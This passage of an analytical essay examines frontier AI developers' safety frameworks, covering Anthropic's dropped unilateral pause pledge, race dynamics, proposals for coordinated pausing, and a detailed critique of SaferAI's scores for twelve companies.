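Anthropic's main reason was that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. In June 2026, Anthropic made a similar case about pauses in general. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* summarised its argument that a lone pause would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Quartz (2026) quoted the company's point that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", so a company that agreed to pause could not easily tell whether its rivals had.

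Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had an escape clause in case a competitor was less careful, and they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep, though they fear that competitors will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

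In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model that can do AI research or dramatically speed it up, and the second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is when a stopping rule would matter most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

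The case against this approach is that companies that measure themselves against each other can all become less safe together. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred, explicitly or by implication, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. To use such a comparison properly, a company has to establish that a competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would add little risk. Companies keep much of this information secret. They can also find it hard to assess their own models. Anthropic was still unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold when it released the model with stronger protections.

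The claim that relaxing safeguards adds little risk depends on how attackers behave. Suppose that two companies offer equally capable models. The criminals in the blackout case get past the careful company's safeguards 5% of the time and the careless company's 50% of the time, and then have a 10% chance of success. The approximate yearly risk would be:

| Careful company's choice | Criminals use only the careless company's model | Criminals pick a model at random | Criminals try both models |
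|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its safeguards | 10% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Relax them to match | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Withdraw its model | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Relaxing the safeguards is harmless only if criminals already know which model has weaker safeguards and use nothing else. Williams and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice, and add that two models may be more useful together than either is alone. The effect of withdrawing is less clear because it depends on how criminals choose models. If they choose at random, withdrawing pushes them towards the careless company, which supports Anthropic's argument for continuing to compete. If they try every model, withdrawing reduces the risk slightly. For accidents, such as bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people using a poorly protected model, so a second such model adds to the harm whatever criminals do.

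Williams and colleagues expect standards to slip either suddenly, when one company defects and the others follow, or gradually, through many steps that each look negligible. OpenAI tries to prevent this by promising to stay more protective than the competitor it is responding to. But if every company stays only slightly more protective than the worst one, standards still fall across the industry when the worst one lowers its own. Anthropic can fairly say that it has not relaxed its current safeguards, but risk also grows when a company keeps its safeguards the same while its models improve, and an industry-wide recommendation does not oblige the company to respond.

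In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, to secure the weights better and improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Constantin adds that Anthropic said weeks earlier that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

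The release pause comes close to SaferAI's rule because it lasts until a safeguard is good enough. It also weakens the claim that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. But Anthropic chose these steps itself, while SaferAI's rule would have bound it in advance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A stop under SaferAI's rule has no end date and could last for years if the missing safeguard were an assurance process that nobody had invented yet. It is hard to believe that any company would keep a promise to stop for that long alone.

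Longer stops probably need an agreement or a law. *Coordinated Pausing*, a GovAI paper, proposes that when one developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, other developers also pause related work and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. In the simplest version, only public pressure would make them comply. Amodei still considers a full halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he wants Congress to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance. If regulators also enforced the stopping rule, a careful company could obey it without losing its lead to domestic competitors, though it could still lose its lead to foreign ones.

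## How SaferAI rates companies against the framework

SaferAI began rating AI companies in October 2024, four months before it published its framework. It scored six companies on a scale of 0 to 5. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.2, and xAI lowest, at 0. Chow (2024) called xAI "the worst offender" in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Campos told TIME that the ratings would fill a gap while governments made no such assessments.

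In July 2025, SaferAI published a second round of ratings, this time in percentages and on 65 criteria. Stelling, Murray and colleagues published the full results for twelve companies that December in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, and revised them in March 2026. All six researchers did the work at SaferAI, and they took the criteria from the SaferAI framework, which three of them had helped write.

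SaferAI's first round of ratings isn't comparable with the later ones. In 2024, SaferAI read everything a company had made public, including research papers and the reports released with new models. Since 2025 it has read only the company's safety framework. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, whose first-round score was twice Meta's. Meta had published a safety framework in the meantime, so some of its gain was probably real. But SaferAI had also stopped counting Google DeepMind's research papers, and nobody can tell from the two scores how much each change mattered.

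Stelling and colleagues narrowed the scope to safety frameworks because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something a company did once. Considering everything companies publish would also favour those that publish a lot. However, the narrower scope means a company may get no credit for work it has done. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but scored 0% for it because its safety framework doesn't mention the practice.

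### How the scoring works

SaferAI uses a checklist for each criterion and gives the company a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if it never mentions the subject and 100% if it covers it in exemplary depth. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns less than a commitment such as "we will". Some criteria have two routes to a full score. For example, a company that can't prove its own security is good enough can have outsiders verify it.

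Meta's result for risk tolerance shows how the scores combine. Meta lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, which earned it 75% for describing a tolerance in words. It got 10% for attaching probabilities, because it had only said it hoped to quantify risks, and 0% for stating a tolerance as probability times severity. These three scores count equally and average about 28%. Meta also got 0% for how it had arrived at its tolerance, which makes up a fifth of the mark, so its overall score for risk tolerance was 22%, the highest of any company.

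SaferAI combines such results into a score for each of the four components, then averages the four scores. Anthropic's overall score is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4, or about 34%.

The weights within each component reflect SaferAI's judgement of what matters, and some are surprising. Setting a risk tolerance counts for 35% of one component, or less than 9% of the total, although Campos and colleagues worry most about companies not having one. The ranking also depends on weighting the components equally. If governance counted half as much as each of the others, OpenAI would lead with 33% and Anthropic would have 32%.

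### What the companies scored

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
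| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the top scorer on each criterion. It is 51%, nearly three times the median, so a typical company could greatly improve its document by copying promises its competitors have already made.

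The published ceiling for risk analysis looks like a mistake. It is 28%, the same as OpenAI's score, which would be right only if no company had scored higher than OpenAI on any criterion in that component. But G42 scored 90% for describing the security that each level of capability requires, while OpenAI scored 10%. Taking the best score on each criterion and applying SaferAI's weights gives a ceiling of about 39% for risk analysis and about 54% overall. Risk analysis still has the lowest ceiling of the four components and the smallest gap between the ceiling and the median.

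Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies face different problems in governance and risk analysis. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company that lacks them has probably chosen not to adopt them. In risk analysis, the methods may not exist yet, which is consistent with the trouble SaferAI's own researchers have had validating risk models. This possibility makes a low score for risk analysis less damning than a low score for governance.

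Companies outside the leading group of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta earned the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. On security, Amazon scored 74% for a section of nearly three pages, while xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 0%. But Naver scored 90% for promising to test its models every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. The leading companies could learn from these examples, though an ambitious promise may be easier to make when a company's models are too weak for anyone to hold it to that promise.

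The most telling gaps are in the numbers the SaferAI framework requires. No company states its risk tolerance as probability times severity, and none scored above 10% for attaching a probability to a harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold is more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither says how likely such an event may be before the company would have to act. The companies also set no measurable limit on how often users may get past their safeguards against misuse. An outsider therefore couldn't do the blackout calculation for any of the twelve companies.

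All twelve companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write about them. This weakens other promises, because an outside test is less useful if the company can suppress the result. None scored above 10% for searching for risks that nobody has listed. OpenAI used to do better on this, because an early version of its Preparedness Framework set up a "dedicated workstream" for new kinds of risk. The median score for assurance processes was 6%.

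### Promises that became weaker

Two companies rewrote their safety frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version, in August, xAI said only that it "may" notify law enforcement and that it may show vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. It also removed the draft's capability thresholds. In July, xAI had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking.

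Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of dangerously fast automated AI research. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and added a clause that lets it weigh its marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding whether to release a model.

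Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may change its mind because it has learned something, or may simplify a document while its internal practice gets stricter. They object that neither company clearly explained its changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the changes reflected learning or backsliding. By contrast, they note, Anthropic published a long explanation for dropping its unilateral pause commitment in version 3.0. The explanation makes that decision easier to judge.

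A company can weaken a commitment with little effect on its overall SaferAI score. A policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for about 3% of the total, and Anthropic's old policy earned half of that. If that mark had dropped to zero and nothing else had changed, Anthropic's overall score would have fallen from 34% to about 33%. Detecting weaker commitments therefore requires tracking the scores for individual criteria.

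The scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five newer versions between February and July 2026.

### Promises and practice

Few companies seem to have responded publicly to the ratings. Google DeepMind did in July 2025, saying that SaferAI hadn't taken all of the company's safety efforts into account, according to Semafor. This is accurate. SaferAI had deliberately stopped counting most of those efforts, so a company with careful staff but a document that lacks detail will score badly.

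The opposite error, giving a company credit for a commitment it doesn't keep, is more worrying. xAI scored 75% for its commitment to tell the public about its risks, and it had committed in its safety framework to sharing test results. Yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the report in which developers normally describe those results.

Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices which companies ought to document publicly. They take a low score to mean that the document, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is reasonable to measure when governments are asking for these documents, and the twelve companies do poorly on it. But the scores don't support the claim that Anthropic, at 34%, manages risk better than Google DeepMind, at 20%.

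Evidence about companies' conduct has to come from other sources. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, followed up on outside evaluators' findings about companies' models since 2023. Of 179 findings that pointed to a significant risk, 154 had no specific, proportionate response that the company had publicly tied to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, but this is still a weakness in practice that a reader of safety frameworks would not see.

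A company can earn credit for a commitment that is inadequate even if the company keeps it. For example, it earns credit for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release, and for hiring an auditor even if the auditor is incompetent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say that judging the quality of such measures would require internal documents and data on how well safeguards work.

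SaferAI's ratings also reward wording that companies have a legal reason to avoid. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own safety framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer "may" to "will", but SaferAI marks companies down for writing "may". Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and regard this as the accountability the documents are supposed to provide. They conclude that companies' current documents are better suited to internal learning than to outside scrutiny. Vague wording is tolerable for internal learning, but it gives a regulator little to enforce.

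### Judgement, the standard and G42

Another difficulty is that scoring requires judgment, such as whether a vague paragraph deserves 25% or 50%. One researcher scored the first three components, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed everything. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact passage. But the reviewers checked existing scores rather than scoring from scratch, so it is hard to know how far two independent raters would differ.

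The study's appendix still has an older set of scores, in which G42 has 42% for governance instead of 38% and Meta has 30% for risk analysis instead of 27%. Changes of three or four points in a component are small compared with the gap between Anthropic and Cohere, but large enough to make Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind meaningless.

The standard itself is open to dispute. SaferAI wrote the framework, turned it into criteria and then scored companies against them, so a company with a sound but different approach would lose points. Companies also lose points for failing to do things nobody yet knows how to do, such as proving that a pair of thresholds keeps risk below a tolerance. Stelling and colleagues say they deliberately chose an aspirational standard because regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries.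 Even a very careful company could not fully meet this standard today, so 34% should not be read as an ordinary exam mark. The peer ceiling is a fairer comparison because it includes only what at least one competitor has already put in writing.

G42 is the most awkward case because SaferAI helped write its safety framework and then ranked the company third, above Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. G42 ranks that high because of governance, where it scored 90% for both its management risk committee and its annual external audits. On the other three components alone, it would come fifth.

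SaferAI discloses its role in the study and publishes the quotations behind G42's scores, so readers can check the scoring for favouritism. But even if the scoring was fair, a company that writes its document with SaferAI's help will cover what SaferAI looks for. G42's score is therefore weak evidence that it manages risk better than Meta does, though it suggests that a company can meet more of SaferAI's criteria if it tries.

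### How other scorecards compare

SaferAI rates Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch covers many safety practices outside the companies' frameworks, while Stelling and colleagues look only for explicit commitments in those documents. Meta makes more such commitments than Google DeepMind on risk modelling, where it scored 41% against 13%, and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

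The *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, supports this explanation. The institute gave Google DeepMind a C- overall and Meta a D, but gave both a D+ for safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's advantage came from areas such as current harms and information sharing, which SaferAI's study mostly leaves out.

The Index has continued with a broader method than SaferAI's. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators for the summer 2026 edition, relying mainly on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The panel accused companies of "moving the goalposts" when they changed their safety pledges. Stelling and colleagues had found something similar at xAI and Google DeepMind.

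SaferAI's ratings agree in several places with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). In the Index, Anthropic came first overall and led in five of six areas, including governance, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. SaferAI also has Anthropic ahead on governance and OpenAI ahead on identifying and analysing risks. Both groups rely heavily on what companies publish, so their agreement is better evidence about the companies' documents than about their internal practices. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the Index and received a failing grade.

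Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the Index but has no score from SaferAI. It is one of six companies that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework and had not done so when Stelling and colleagues did their study. Leaving these companies out makes the industry look better than it is. If SaferAI had given each of them 0%, the median would have been about 13% instead of 18%.
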